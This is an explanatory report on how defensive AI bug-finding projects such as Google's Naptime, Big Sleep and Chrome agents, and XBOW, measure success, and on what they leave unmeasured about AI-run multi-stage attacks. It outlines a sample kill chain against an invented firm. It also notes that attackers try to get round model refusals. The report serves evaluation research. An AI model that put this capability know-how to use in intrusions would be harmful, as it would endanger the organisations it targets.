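# Defensive AI bug-finding projects and what they leave unmeasured about AI-enabled attack

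## Bugs, attacks and the two reasons for testing AI on them

AI bug-finding projects use AI systems to find security flaws in software, and often to repair them, before attackers can exploit them. Google, several security companies and a US government competition have run such projects since 2023, and they report their results as flaws found, flaws fixed or leaderboard rankings. Over the same period, other testers have given the same kinds of AI model hacking tasks to find out how dangerous the models could be if misused. Both kinds of work use many of the same terms, and the same organisation sometimes does both, so readers can easily mistake a result from one for a result from the other.

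### Flaws and how people find them

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to make a system do what its owner does not want. For example, a login page might admit anyone who leaves the password box empty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, many of which cover an organisation's procedures and internal controls as well as code. Under these broader definitions, a help desk that resets the password of any confident caller is also vulnerable. Bug-finding projects deal almost entirely with vulnerabilities in code, which are what people usually mean by "bugs" or "flaws".

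An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw. Many inputs that trigger a flaw only crash the software, but a working exploit gives the attacker control. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the people who install it. For the login page, the patch would be a line of code that rejects empty passwords.

A zero-day is, roughly, a flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a repair ready. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, relied on several. NIST's *zero day attack* entry uses the term in a looser sense, requiring only that the vulnerability was previously unknown. Google uses a stricter definition, counting a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a public patch existed, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.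 *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), is the source of that count of 90. An AI system that discovers an unknown flaw and reports it privately to the maker has found a zero-day only in the looser sense.

Two kinds of flaw come up often in AI bug-finding. Memory-safety flaws are coding errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program sets aside room for a 20-character name but writes all 200 characters that a user typed, overwriting whatever is next in memory. Web-application flaws occur in websites and online services. SQL injection, for instance, exploits a site that puts what a visitor types into a search box directly into a database command. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2015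 data breach at the British telecoms company TalkTalk as an example.

Fuzzing is an automated way of finding flaws that long predates language models. A tool feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input and watches for crashes. Okun and Fong's *Fuzz Testing for Software Assurance* gives Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read secrets from the memory of web servers, as an example of a bug that fuzzing can catch. OpenSSF's *Fuzzing* entry explains that fuzzing is attractive because the tester doesn't need to know the correct output, only that the program broke. A crash is therefore very easy to use as a success check, the rule that decides whether an attempt counts. But SQL injection usually crashes nothing, so a project that hunts web flaws needs some other check.

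### An intrusion in seven stages

A flaw does harm only if an attacker is able to exploit it. The attacker also needs a path to reach it, as IEEE, the engineers' association, points out. The best-known description of what else an attacker must do comes from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, whose security staff studied intrusions into the company's own networks. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, together called a kill chain or, more generally, an attack chain.

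Suppose that someone wants the customer contracts of Harrow Freight, an invented haulage firm.

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker reads Harrow's website and a trade-fair programme, and learns the bookkeeper's name and that suppliers send their invoices by email.
2. Weaponization: the attacker joins an exploit for a flaw in a common document viewer to a remote-access program, and packs both into a file that looks like an invoice.
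3. Delivery: the attacker emails the file to the bookkeeper.
4. Exploitation: the bookkeeper opens the file, and the flaw in the viewer allows the attacker's code to run.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor that will still be there after the computer restarts.
6. Command and control: the backdoor connects to a server outside the firm, and from there the attacker can give the bookkeeper's computer instructions.
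7. Actions on objectives: the attacker moves from that computer to the file server and copies the contracts out.

The flaw in the document viewer mattered at stages two and four. It did not help the attacker pick out the bookkeeper, write an email that a busy person would open, or keep the backdoor hidden once it was in place. Moving around the network at the end may require further flaws, or only a stolen password. Stage four does not always require a software flaw either. Hutchins and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit the users themselves, or use a feature of the operating system that runs code automatically.

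They objected to security vendors advertising "zero day protection", because "the exploit is but one change in a broader process". They illustrated this with three intrusion attempts from one campaign over seven months. In the December attempt, the attackers used a zero-day for which the defenders had no remedy, but the defenders recognised the way the attackers had packaged the exploit and blocked its delivery.

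Because an attacker has to get through every stage, a defender who reliably blocks one of them stops the attack. If the maker of the document viewer repairs the flaw and Harrow installs the patch, the attack ends at stage four, and nobody at Harrow needs to know how good the attacker would have been at stages five to seven. A bug-finding project can therefore do a great deal of good while measuring only one stage, but someone estimating whether AI could rob Harrow needs to know about the others too. If an attacker succeeds at each of the seven stages 80% of the time, and the stages are independent (an unrealistic assumption, since real attackers retry and adapt), the whole attack succeeds about 21% of the time. Making the attacker perfect at exploitation alone raises that figure only to about 26%.

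MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what real attackers do (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK®*, 2018). It lists attackers' short-term goals ("tactics") and the particular means of achieving each one ("techniques"), which gives more detail than seven broad stages do. The October 2026 edition for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

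AI models can be uneven across the stages of an attack. When Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, it succeeded on 40% of the tasks about staying hidden and 6.25% of the tasks about exploiting vulnerabilities. They suggest that staying hidden depended less on long runs of exact syntax, where the model tended to make mistakes. The percentages are now of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced this one and 50 challenges split across several skills is a small sample. The ordering is still instructive, because a tester who had looked only at exploitation would have dismissed the model as incapable. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, exploitation received much of the attention in AI cyber evaluations.

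### Why one discovery serves both sides

Defenders want to know where a flaw is and what triggers it so they can write a patch, and attackers want the same information so they can write an exploit.

In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a small database engine built into a vast number of programs. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, reports that only attackers had known about the flaw until then, and that Google, acting on intelligence that they were about to use it, was able to stop them. The same flaw was useful first to attackers and then to defenders, and its value changed with who else knew about it and whether a patch existed. On the attacking side, United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Google has also found a zero-day exploit that it believes to be the first that attackers developed with AI.

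Whether AI bug-finding helps attackers or defenders more is harder to say, and the usual summaries disagree. The US National Academies' consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats the familiar view that an attacker needs one exploitable vulnerability while a defender must secure everything. Hutchins and colleagues denied that persistent attackers have any inherent advantage, since they must complete every stage of an attack and the defender need stop only one. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the number of ways into a system and the second is about the stages that follow. Harrow has many ways in, and each of them leads to an attack with several stages. A tally of bugs found and fixed is evidence about the number of ways in, but it provides little evidence about how well AI handles the stages.

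The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it speeds up their work more easily than defenders' work. Attackers can use AI to do reconnaissance, find bugs and deceive staff in less time and fewer steps. Patching is harder to speed up because teams must coordinate and a careless patch can break the system it was meant to protect.

### Who does the testing, and why

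The stated purpose of the bug-finding projects is protection. Google's best-known effort is Big Sleep, the successor to a research agent called Naptime. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built it with Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software. Security vendors sell AI tools that look for weaknesses in their customers' systems. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Descriptions of this work consistently emphasize defense. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, writes that AI can "give the advantage back to security defenders". Defensive framing, as used here, is the habit of presenting and designing AI security work around what it does for the people who protect software.

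People who test AI for safety reasons take the attacker's side and want to know how dangerous a model could be, usually so that somebody can decide what safeguards it needs. AI developers' safety teams do some of this testing, often with capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated leading models since November 2023 in areas "critical to national security and public safety", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also tests models on simulated company networks. Irregular, a private firm that builds tests of this kind, supplied the 50 unpublished challenges for the Gemini test under its earlier name, Pattern Labs. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial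 with human participants that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK institute.

Some organisations do both. Google DeepMind helped build Big Sleep and also produced the Gemini evaluation. Anthropic tests its own models for dangerous hacking ability, and through Project Glasswing it has given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that can both find and exploit flaws. A single paper can also serve both purposes. Rodriguez and colleagues evaluate what a model could do for attackers, and present the evaluation throughout as a way to help defenders decide where to spend their money.

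### Three questions about attack, and one explanation to test

A count of bugs leaves three things open about AI and attack.

Can AI carry out a whole attack? At Harrow, it would have to get from the trade-fair programme to the copied contracts, with each stage building on the last and, in a realistic case, someone monitoring the network.

Security researchers call the difference that AI makes to a person's performance "uplift". Professionals direct the AI agents in the bug-finding projects, so the results are poor evidence of how much a chatbot or an agent would help an unskilled person working at home.

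An autonomous campaign is an attack operation, often against many targets, in which AI does most of the work without human direction. The AI has to choose victims, recover from failures and decide what to do next, possibly for weeks, whereas a bug-finder is finished once it files its report.

Rodriguez and colleagues list much the same risks from advanced AI in this field: more people able to launch sophisticated attacks, attacks at greater scale and speed, and new threats from autonomous systems.

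Bug-finding projects may leave these matters unmeasured because their purpose is defensive. A team whose product is a patch has little reason to pay for a test of backdoors or stolen passwords, and may not want to publish one. This explanation is plausible but needs testing, because there are others. The law restricts what anyone may do to other people's systems. A month-long intrusion is also harder to score than a crash or the recovery of a hidden string. And early models were so weak that they would have scored zero on tests of a full attack.

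Some evidence already counts against the simplest version of the claim. Defenders created both Lockheed Martin's seven stages and the ATT&CK catalogue, and both cover the attack well beyond the exploit. Rodriguez and colleagues complain that evaluations of AI attack ability, including those by safety teams, neglected evasion and persistence (keeping a foothold in a network over time). If people with no defensive product to promote left the same gaps in the same years, the framing cannot be the whole cause. The claim would be supported if bug-finding projects kept counting only bugs even after models had become capable and simulated networks had made it legal and practical to test whole attacks, while safety-motivated testers went on to test them.

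## How Google's bug-finding agents decide what counts as success

Glazunov and Brand (2024), two members of Project Zero, described Naptime, Big Sleep's predecessor, in the post *Project Naptime: Evaluating Offensive Security Capabilities of Large Language Models*. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), a paper on finding memory-safety flaws, credits Naptime and Big Sleep with establishing the use of AI agents that have tools and verify their own findings. Naptime usually counted an attempt as a success if the program under test crashed.

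### Inside Naptime

Naptime gives a language model four tools that mimic how a human researcher works. The code browser lets the model look up any function or variable in the program and find references to it. The Python tool lets it run small scripts, which helps because an input that triggers a flaw often has to be exactly the right length. The debugger runs the program on inputs the model proposes and can pause it partway through so that the model can inspect the values in memory. The model uses the reporter to either report success or give up.

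When the model reports success, a separate component called the controller checks whether the success condition holds, and the model cannot change the result by arguing. In a typical attempt, the model reads some code, guesses what input might break it, builds and runs that input, looks at what went wrong, then adjusts its guess and tries again. The published tests allowed up to 16 steps per attempt.

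A program that writes a few bytes past the end of a buffer may keep running without crashing. Glazunov and Brand therefore built their target programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and stops it when it accesses memory it should not.

They also proposed five principles for testing language models on this kind of work. Testers should let the model reason at length, let it interact with the program so that it can correct near misses, and give it specialised tools. Software should be able to verify any proposed solution automatically and with complete certainty, which they call "perfect verification". The model should also make several independent attempts, because it was bad at pursuing more than one idea within a single attempt.

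Repeated attempts are much more useful with perfect verification than without it. Suppose a model solves a task one time in five. If its attempts are independent, ten of them will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a crash identifies the success, the failed attempts waste only computing time. Otherwise, a human reviewer has to read all ten confident answers to find it. An attacker on a live network can't retry as freely, since any failed attempt might alert someone.

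A crash also gives the software's maintainers something they can reproduce. Glazunov and Brand think this precision is a significant reason fuzzing has spread much further than static analysis, in which a tool looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Including the crashing input makes a bug report much harder to fake, which matters to maintainers. *SoK*, a 2026 review of AI vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, notes that in 2025 the maintainer of curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, found most AI-written bug reports invalid.

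### How Meta's test hid an ability

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on part of *CyberSecEval 2*, a benchmark that Meta had released two months earlier (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark's small, flawed programs are computer-generated, mostly at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model must supply an input that overwrites a particular number elsewhere in memory. It earns half a point for changing the number at all and a full point for changing it to a value in the required range. In the advanced memory-corruption tests, the model earns one point if it makes the program crash and nothing otherwise.

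In Meta's paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models then available, scored 0.05 on the first kind of test and 0.16 on the second. No model did well, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. The model received an entire source file and had to reply with a single string in a fixed format. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or try again. Glazunov and Brand reran the tests both with Meta's method and with Naptime.

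| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Meta's paper | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, without an accidental easy crash | n/a | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In both memory-corruption rows, the reruns with Meta's prompt use AddressSanitizer.

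On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the tools. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts without it reached only 0.20, all from half points. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools (0.21 after 20 attempts, against 0.19 without them), which suggests that Naptime helped only models that were already fairly good.

The memory-corruption result is less impressive than the jump from 0.16 to 0.76 suggests. Adding AddressSanitizer doubled the score to 0.32 before the model had any new tools at all, because it made crashes easier to detect consistently. For a single attempt, Naptime then added only 0.04. Most of the remaining gain came from repeated attempts, and some of it came from a mistake in the benchmark. Many of the test programs contained an assertion, a line that halts a program if something its programmers took for granted turns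 out to be false, and the model could trip this one with almost any odd character. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, 0.76 fell to 0.55. (Their introduction measures the rise from 0.24, but their own table gives 0.16 as GPT-4 Turbo's score in Meta's paper.)

Retrying also helped only to a limited extent. If every memory-corruption program had been equally hard, a model that succeeded 36% of the time should have solved nearly 99% of them within ten attempts. GPT-4 Turbo solved 69%, so some of the programs were probably close to impossible for it.

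These models are long out of date, so their scores don't show what AI can do now, but they still show how much results depend on testing methods. On buffer overflows, the same model went from almost complete failure to a perfect score within two months. Glazunov and Brand warned that testers could overlook a breakthrough because of limits in their methods. When they added one sentence telling Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its buffer-overflow score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A low score in this field is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, at least until someone has made a serious effort to draw the ability out. A high score can also mislead, as the accidental assertion shows.

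### "Offensive security capabilities"

Naptime, whose title describes an evaluation of offensive security capabilities, scored models on whether they could crash small artificial programs or overwrite a number in them. The overwriting test is somewhat closer to what attackers do, since the model has to write a chosen value rather than cause just any damage, and GPT-4 Turbo got full marks on it. But the evaluation didn't test breaking into a computer, staying hidden or stealing anything. For Harrow, the freight firm in the earlier example, the equivalent of a Naptime success would be an invoice that crashes the document viewer.

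Glazunov and Brand wrote that there is "a large difference" between isolated challenges and autonomous offensive security research. A challenge always contains a bug and receives its input by the same simple route, whereas much of the work in real research is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker could control in a large, complex system. They compared solving the challenges to running a well-aimed fuzzer during a manual review, and thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to researchers' daily work.

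The title also bears on whether defensive framing explains what bug-finding projects measure. In June 2024 Google's researchers were writing about offence, and their usual success check was a crash. In November 2024, when Google Project Zero announced Big Sleep's first find, the team wrote of its "tremendous defensive potential", and the check was still a crash. Because the check stayed the same when the framing changed, there is some evidence that they chose crashes because crashes are easy to verify. The evidence isn't strong, since Project Zero's job was defensive throughout, even when its members' titles mentioned offence.

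### The first SQLite find

Google's researchers chose the database engine SQLite for Big Sleep's first extensive trial on real software. A team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had recently found a flaw in SQLite, and the researchers wanted to see if they could find a more serious one.

The team used variant analysis, which means looking for relatives of a known bug. Attackers often exploit variants of flaws that developers have already patched, and the team thought a concrete starting point would suit language models better than an open-ended search of the whole program. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the altered lines and the programmer's note and asked it to look for related problems in the current code.

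The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite handles search conditions in "virtual tables", which look like ordinary database tables but get their contents from code. The agent hypothesized that SQLite might still mishandle some of these conditions, and it named two functions to examine. It then adapted a test that had come with the change. The test failed because it needed a module missing from the team's copy of SQLite, so the agent found a built-in virtual table in the source code and rewrote the test to use it.

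The program eventually stopped at a failed assertion in a function that the agent had not set out to examine. SQLite sometimes stores −1 as a special marker in place of a column number, and this function didn't handle the marker. The agent had been vague about what it was looking for, but once it had a crash to work from, it explained the cause well. The team considered its final summary almost ready to send to SQLite's developers. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and the developers fixed it the same day. It had not yet reached an official release, so it never affected SQLite's users.

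The agent proved that a certain query makes a test version of SQLite halt at an assertion. The people on the team worked out that the version ordinary users run, which does not contain the assertion, would carry on, write to memory just before the start of a buffer and damage a value it was about to rely on. They judged this "likely exploitable". They did not describe building a working exploit, and they had little reason to build one because they wanted the flaw fixed.

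The easy crash in Meta's benchmark was also a failed assertion. It was accidental and of no interest, and Glazunov and Brand removed it because it inflated the scores. The failed assertion in SQLite, however, pointed to a serious flaw. An automatic check for crashes would accept either, so people who understood the program had to decide which one an attacker could use.

The team also asked why fuzzing had not found the flaw first. Part of the reason was that one of the existing fuzzing set-ups for SQLite left out the relevant feature, and another used an older version of the function that did not have the bug. The team then ran a well-known fuzzer, AFL, on the same program they had given the agent, and it did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours. This result is weak evidence against fuzzing because, as the team acknowledged, AFL is poorly suited to database queries. Most of the random text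 it produces isn't a valid query. The team thought a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

Google did not report how many code changes the agent reviewed, how many runs found nothing or how much the search cost. One success shows that the agent could find a real flaw in heavily tested software, which was a new result, but without those figures readers can't tell how often it would do so again.

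### What a crash lets through and what it misses

Later work has shown that the details of the check affect what counts as success. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long security tasks in large programs, grades each crashing input on three versions of the target. If the input still crashes the fully patched version, the agent may have hit something other than the flaw under test. Sometimes that other flaw is more valuable. These crashes included two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The researchers developed one of the crashes until it could run code of their choosing, and Chrome's reward programme accepted it as exploitable and paid $20,000. Neither Naptime nor Big Sleep's SQLite trial scored this step from a crash to a working exploit.

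Crash checks miss other flaws besides SQL injection. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) explain that serious flaws in V8 now rarely begin as plain memory errors. Most are logic bugs, in which the code does the wrong thing without any visible sign, and memory is damaged only when someone exploits them. A search guided by crashes is likely to miss these bugs. Park and Yun's agent instead reasons about past bugs, but it must still write and run a demonstration before a find counts.

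Lbath and colleagues stop at much the same point as Google's agents. Their review covers whether AI can find a flaw, prove it real and repair it. They count a working exploit as proof but leave out what an attacker does next, such as intruding into a system. They also leave out social engineering and network configuration because, they say, these lack a comparable way to check whether a result is correct. The group includes researchers from NIST and two universities and has no bug-finding product to promote, so a shortage of good checks seems to explain these omissions better than defensive framing does.

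### A foiled attack and a list of twenty

In July 2025 Google reported a different kind of success, involving CVE-2025-6965, the SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Walker believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

The agent had a good deal of help finding the flaw. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw they meant to use. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to narrow the search to the specific flaw. Google declined to identify the attackers or describe the clues. SecurityWeek's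 *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* adds that the company refused to share any details of how the agent had stopped the attempt.

Stopping a real attack is a much more meaningful success than crashing a test program, but the evidence for it is much thinner. For the 2024 find, Google published the faulty code, the starting point and long extracts from the agent's working. For the 2025 find, outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed, but they have to take Google's word that an attack was imminent. They also cannot tell how much the clues helped, or how long the search would have taken without Big Sleep. The find may well be "a very significant step for defenders", as Google Cloud called it. But the agent was working with a large intelligence team on a narrow question, so the find is little evidence of what the agent could do for an attacker who had no such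 clues.

A few weeks later Google published its first list of Big Sleep's finds, 20 flaws in mostly open-source software such as FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the image editor ImageMagick. In BDTechTube's *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch story, a Google spokesperson says that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and that a human expert checked each one before Google reported it. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that all 20 had the same priority for fixing and that their impact ranged from low to high. The impact ratings estimate what could happen if someone exploited the flaws.

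The published figures don't include how many of the agent's candidates the human experts rejected, so they don't show how much the 20 successes relied on those experts.

They also cannot show what Big Sleep misses, but Park and Yun found one example. Big Sleep had found a flaw in one of V8's compilers, where the code stored a count in a space too small to hold it. Park and Yun gave that flaw to their own agent as a starting point, and it found the same mistake in another V8 compiler. Google may never have pointed Big Sleep at the second compiler, so this is weak evidence about the agent's ability. But it shows that someone reading a list of finds cannot tell whether the rest of the code is free of flaws or has not been checked.

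### Chrome's thousand fixes

In *Stronger with every update*, published on 30 July 2026, Chrome's security team announced that it had fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing flaws, now check new changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. These checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May, including a critical one. SecurityWeek reported that Google had patched over 1,800 Chrome bugs in 2026 by the end of July.

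Much of the searching was done by a third system, an agent the team had built on Gemini early in the year to look for flaws across the wider Chrome codebase. It appears to rely less on crashes than Naptime did. Google says that its AI analyses Chrome's source code "strictly at rest", which presumably means without running it. The team also added a "critic" agent, which reads developers' notes about which parts of the code should trust which. A later, largely automated stage looks for a proof of concept in each report and tests whether the bug can be reproduced. So some of the verification seems to have moved from the agent's own search to the process that sorts its reports.

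The figure of 1,072 counts fixes and doesn't show how many of the bugs AI found. Outside researchers were also sending in far more reports, and by March Chrome had received more in 2026 than in all of 2025. Google does not separate its own finds from theirs, or Big Sleep's from those of the newer agent. The release notes add little detail. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), which covers a September version with 230 security fixes, credits one critical flaw simply to "Google". Across the industry, Lbath and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the CVE records published in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as a finder, although the total number of records had more than doubled.

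Google also gives no error rate for its agents, no cost per flaw and no estimate of how many of the 1,072 bugs an attacker could have exploited. Other developers have published some of these figures. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6% of them. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, 5,087 had been reported to maintainers and 629 were known to be patched.

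The results from another Google agent, which belongs to its security subsidiary Mandiant, show how much the choice of count matters. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, the agent produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, which had led to 12 CVE numbers, with about a dozen more flaws still going through disclosure. A finding can be correct and never receive a CVE number, so the gap between the two figures isn't an error rate. But a company could honestly advertise either figure, even though the first is more than a thousand times the second.

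Counting fixes makes sense for browser maintainers. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, gives the team's reasoning as "more security bugs found means more security bugs fixed". A maintainer who can fix a flaw in a day gains little from spending a week finding out whether someone could have exploited it.

The find that convinced many on the Chrome team of AI's potential was a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years and could trick Chrome into reading files on the user's computer. To use it, an attacker would first have to take control of the renderer, the part of Chrome that displays web pages and is walled off from everything else, which would normally require a separate flaw. Google has described how its agents find such flaws one at a time, but its account of the Chrome work includes no results on whether they could combine two of them into an attack.

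## How vendors and competitions count web flaws and repairs

Web flaws rarely cause crashes, so many companies that sell AI web testing check for success with capture-the-flag tasks. The designer of each task hides a string, called the flag, where only a successful attack should reach it. A system that returns the right string has almost certainly exploited the flaw.

### XBOW's 104 tasks

XBOW, a start-up whose AI agents attack customers' web applications to find weak points, commissioned one of the best-known benchmarks for this work. Waisman (2024) explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the company hired several penetration-testing firms, which attack clients' systems with permission. XBOW told the firms which kinds of flaw to cover and let them design the tasks. They built 104 small web applications, all new so that no model could have memorised the answers.

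XBOW then gave five professional testers 40 hours to solve as many tasks as they could. According to XBOW, the most experienced tester solved 85% and the next best 59%. The company's own system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes, although the best human did better on the hardest tasks. This was a striking result for August 2024, but the speed comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because 40 hours was the testers' time limit and software, unlike a person, can work on many tasks at once.

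ZeroPath, another security vendor, complained in *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* (2024) that the tasks contained hints that favoured AI and did not test for false alarms. The lack of false-alarm tests matters more to prospective buyers. Every task contains a flaw, so a system is not penalised for reporting flaws everywhere, but on a real website somebody has to read each false report.

The tasks no longer separate good systems from very good ones. The vendor Penetrify advertises that its product solves all 104, with scans starting at $37.50. Shannon, a rival tool, solved 100 in a version of the tasks without the hints, although it could read the applications' source code. Waisman used a marker to ask AI developers to keep the tasks out of training data, but they have been public since 2024 and some newer models may have been trained on them.

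### Hack The Box and the all-or-nothing flag

Hack The Box, a company that trains hackers, based its test on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most serious risks to web applications. The company's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) describes ten models attempting ten challenges ten times each. Every model had the same instructions and tools, including a command line and a planner for tracking its work. Each had 100 turns to submit the correct flag and got no credit for partial progress.

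Most models solved the easy challenges almost every time and did much worse on the medium ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the hard challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one of them once, and the other eight models solved none. Hack The Box concluded that human experts "still vastly outperform AI" in creative exploitation and long-range planning. It was judging models from late 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

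The scores were probably too low even for those models. Many ran out of turns on the hard challenges, so a higher limit might have produced more successes. Hack The Box also noticed that safety training made some models hesitate. A customer choosing a product can reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but doing so is a mistake when estimating danger, because a model that refuses may still have the ability, and attackers try to get round refusals.

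All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't show where an attempt failed. A model that finds the flaw and gets into the application but looks for the flag in the wrong folder scores zero, the same as a model that makes no progress.

### First place on HackerOne

XBOW's customers were happy with its results on artificial tasks and open-source programs, but others in the field asked how it would perform on live websites whose code it could not read. In response, the company entered its agents on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems and often pay "bug bounties" for valid reports. HackerOne ranks participants by the number and severity of the flaws they report, according to TechSpot. In June 2025 XBOW became the first AI system to top the US ranking, with a reputation score nearly 25% higher than its closest human competitor's. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW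 on HackerOne*, reports that it also finished the second quarter in first place worldwide, and that the company then stopped competing for rank so it could concentrate on customers.

A live website has no planted flag to prove that an attack worked, so XBOW built "validators", separate programs that check each suspected flaw. One validator checks for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers, by opening the page in a browser and confirming that the code ran. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says that some validators use a language model. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, nevertheless attributes its success to fixed checks. He warns against trusting a language model that reports a vulnerability in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

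After the validators and a human reviewer at XBOW, the companies that owned the websites gave the final verdict. XBOW published the results for its nearly 1,060 reports:

| Status of XBOW's report | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, mostly without a repair so far) | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
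| New or awaiting review | 158 |

These figures don't support the same post's statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real and actionable problem. Of the 886 reports with a verdict, owners had accepted 433, or 49%, as new and valid. Adding the duplicates, which are usually real flaws that someone else reported first, gives 72%. XBOW says that many of the "informative" reports broke programme rules, such as a ban on reporting flaws in third-party software, so they weren't necessarily mistakes. Even so, owners rated 296 flaws from one 90-day period high or critical in severity, and they had no obvious reason to favour XBOW.

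The ranking is less informative than the verdicts because it rewards volume, and software that can scan thousands of websites at once will collect points faster than an equally skilled person. XBOW's staff also built a system to pick out promising targets and sorted through some of the programmes' rules by hand, so "fully autonomous" describes the search for flaws better than it describes the whole operation.

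### Where permission runs out

A company that runs a bug-bounty programme invites strangers to attack its website, but limits what they may touch and how far they may go. Testers must usually stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. If Harrow Freight ran such a programme, a tester who found a way into its customer database could demonstrate the flaw with one harmless query and would then have to report it. Copying the contracts, leaving a backdoor or moving on to the file server would break the rules and possibly the law. Programmes can also restrict testers' methods. One did not allow "automatic scanners" and removed XBOW for that reason.

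Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, argues that AI is more dangerous than many people think. He objects to the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. His best counterexample is an XBOW agent that took 48 steps to turn a minor flaw into a way of reading a file from a web server. But he concedes that the report meant attacks that continue through a network, keep a foothold and steal data, whereas XBOW works in "a scoped pentesting context, not unconstrained attack chains".

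The 48 steps are good evidence against the idea that AI agents always lose track of long tasks. But all of them served to exploit one weakness in one application, so they belong almost entirely to stage four, exploitation, in Lockheed Martin's scheme. Bug-bounty results can't provide evidence about the later stages, because a tester who went that far would be expelled from the program.

XBOW's published results stop at proof of a flaw because the owners of real systems won't permit more. Defensive framing is a less likely explanation, since Ziegler calls the company's work "autonomous offensive security" and XBOW advertises how well its agents attack.

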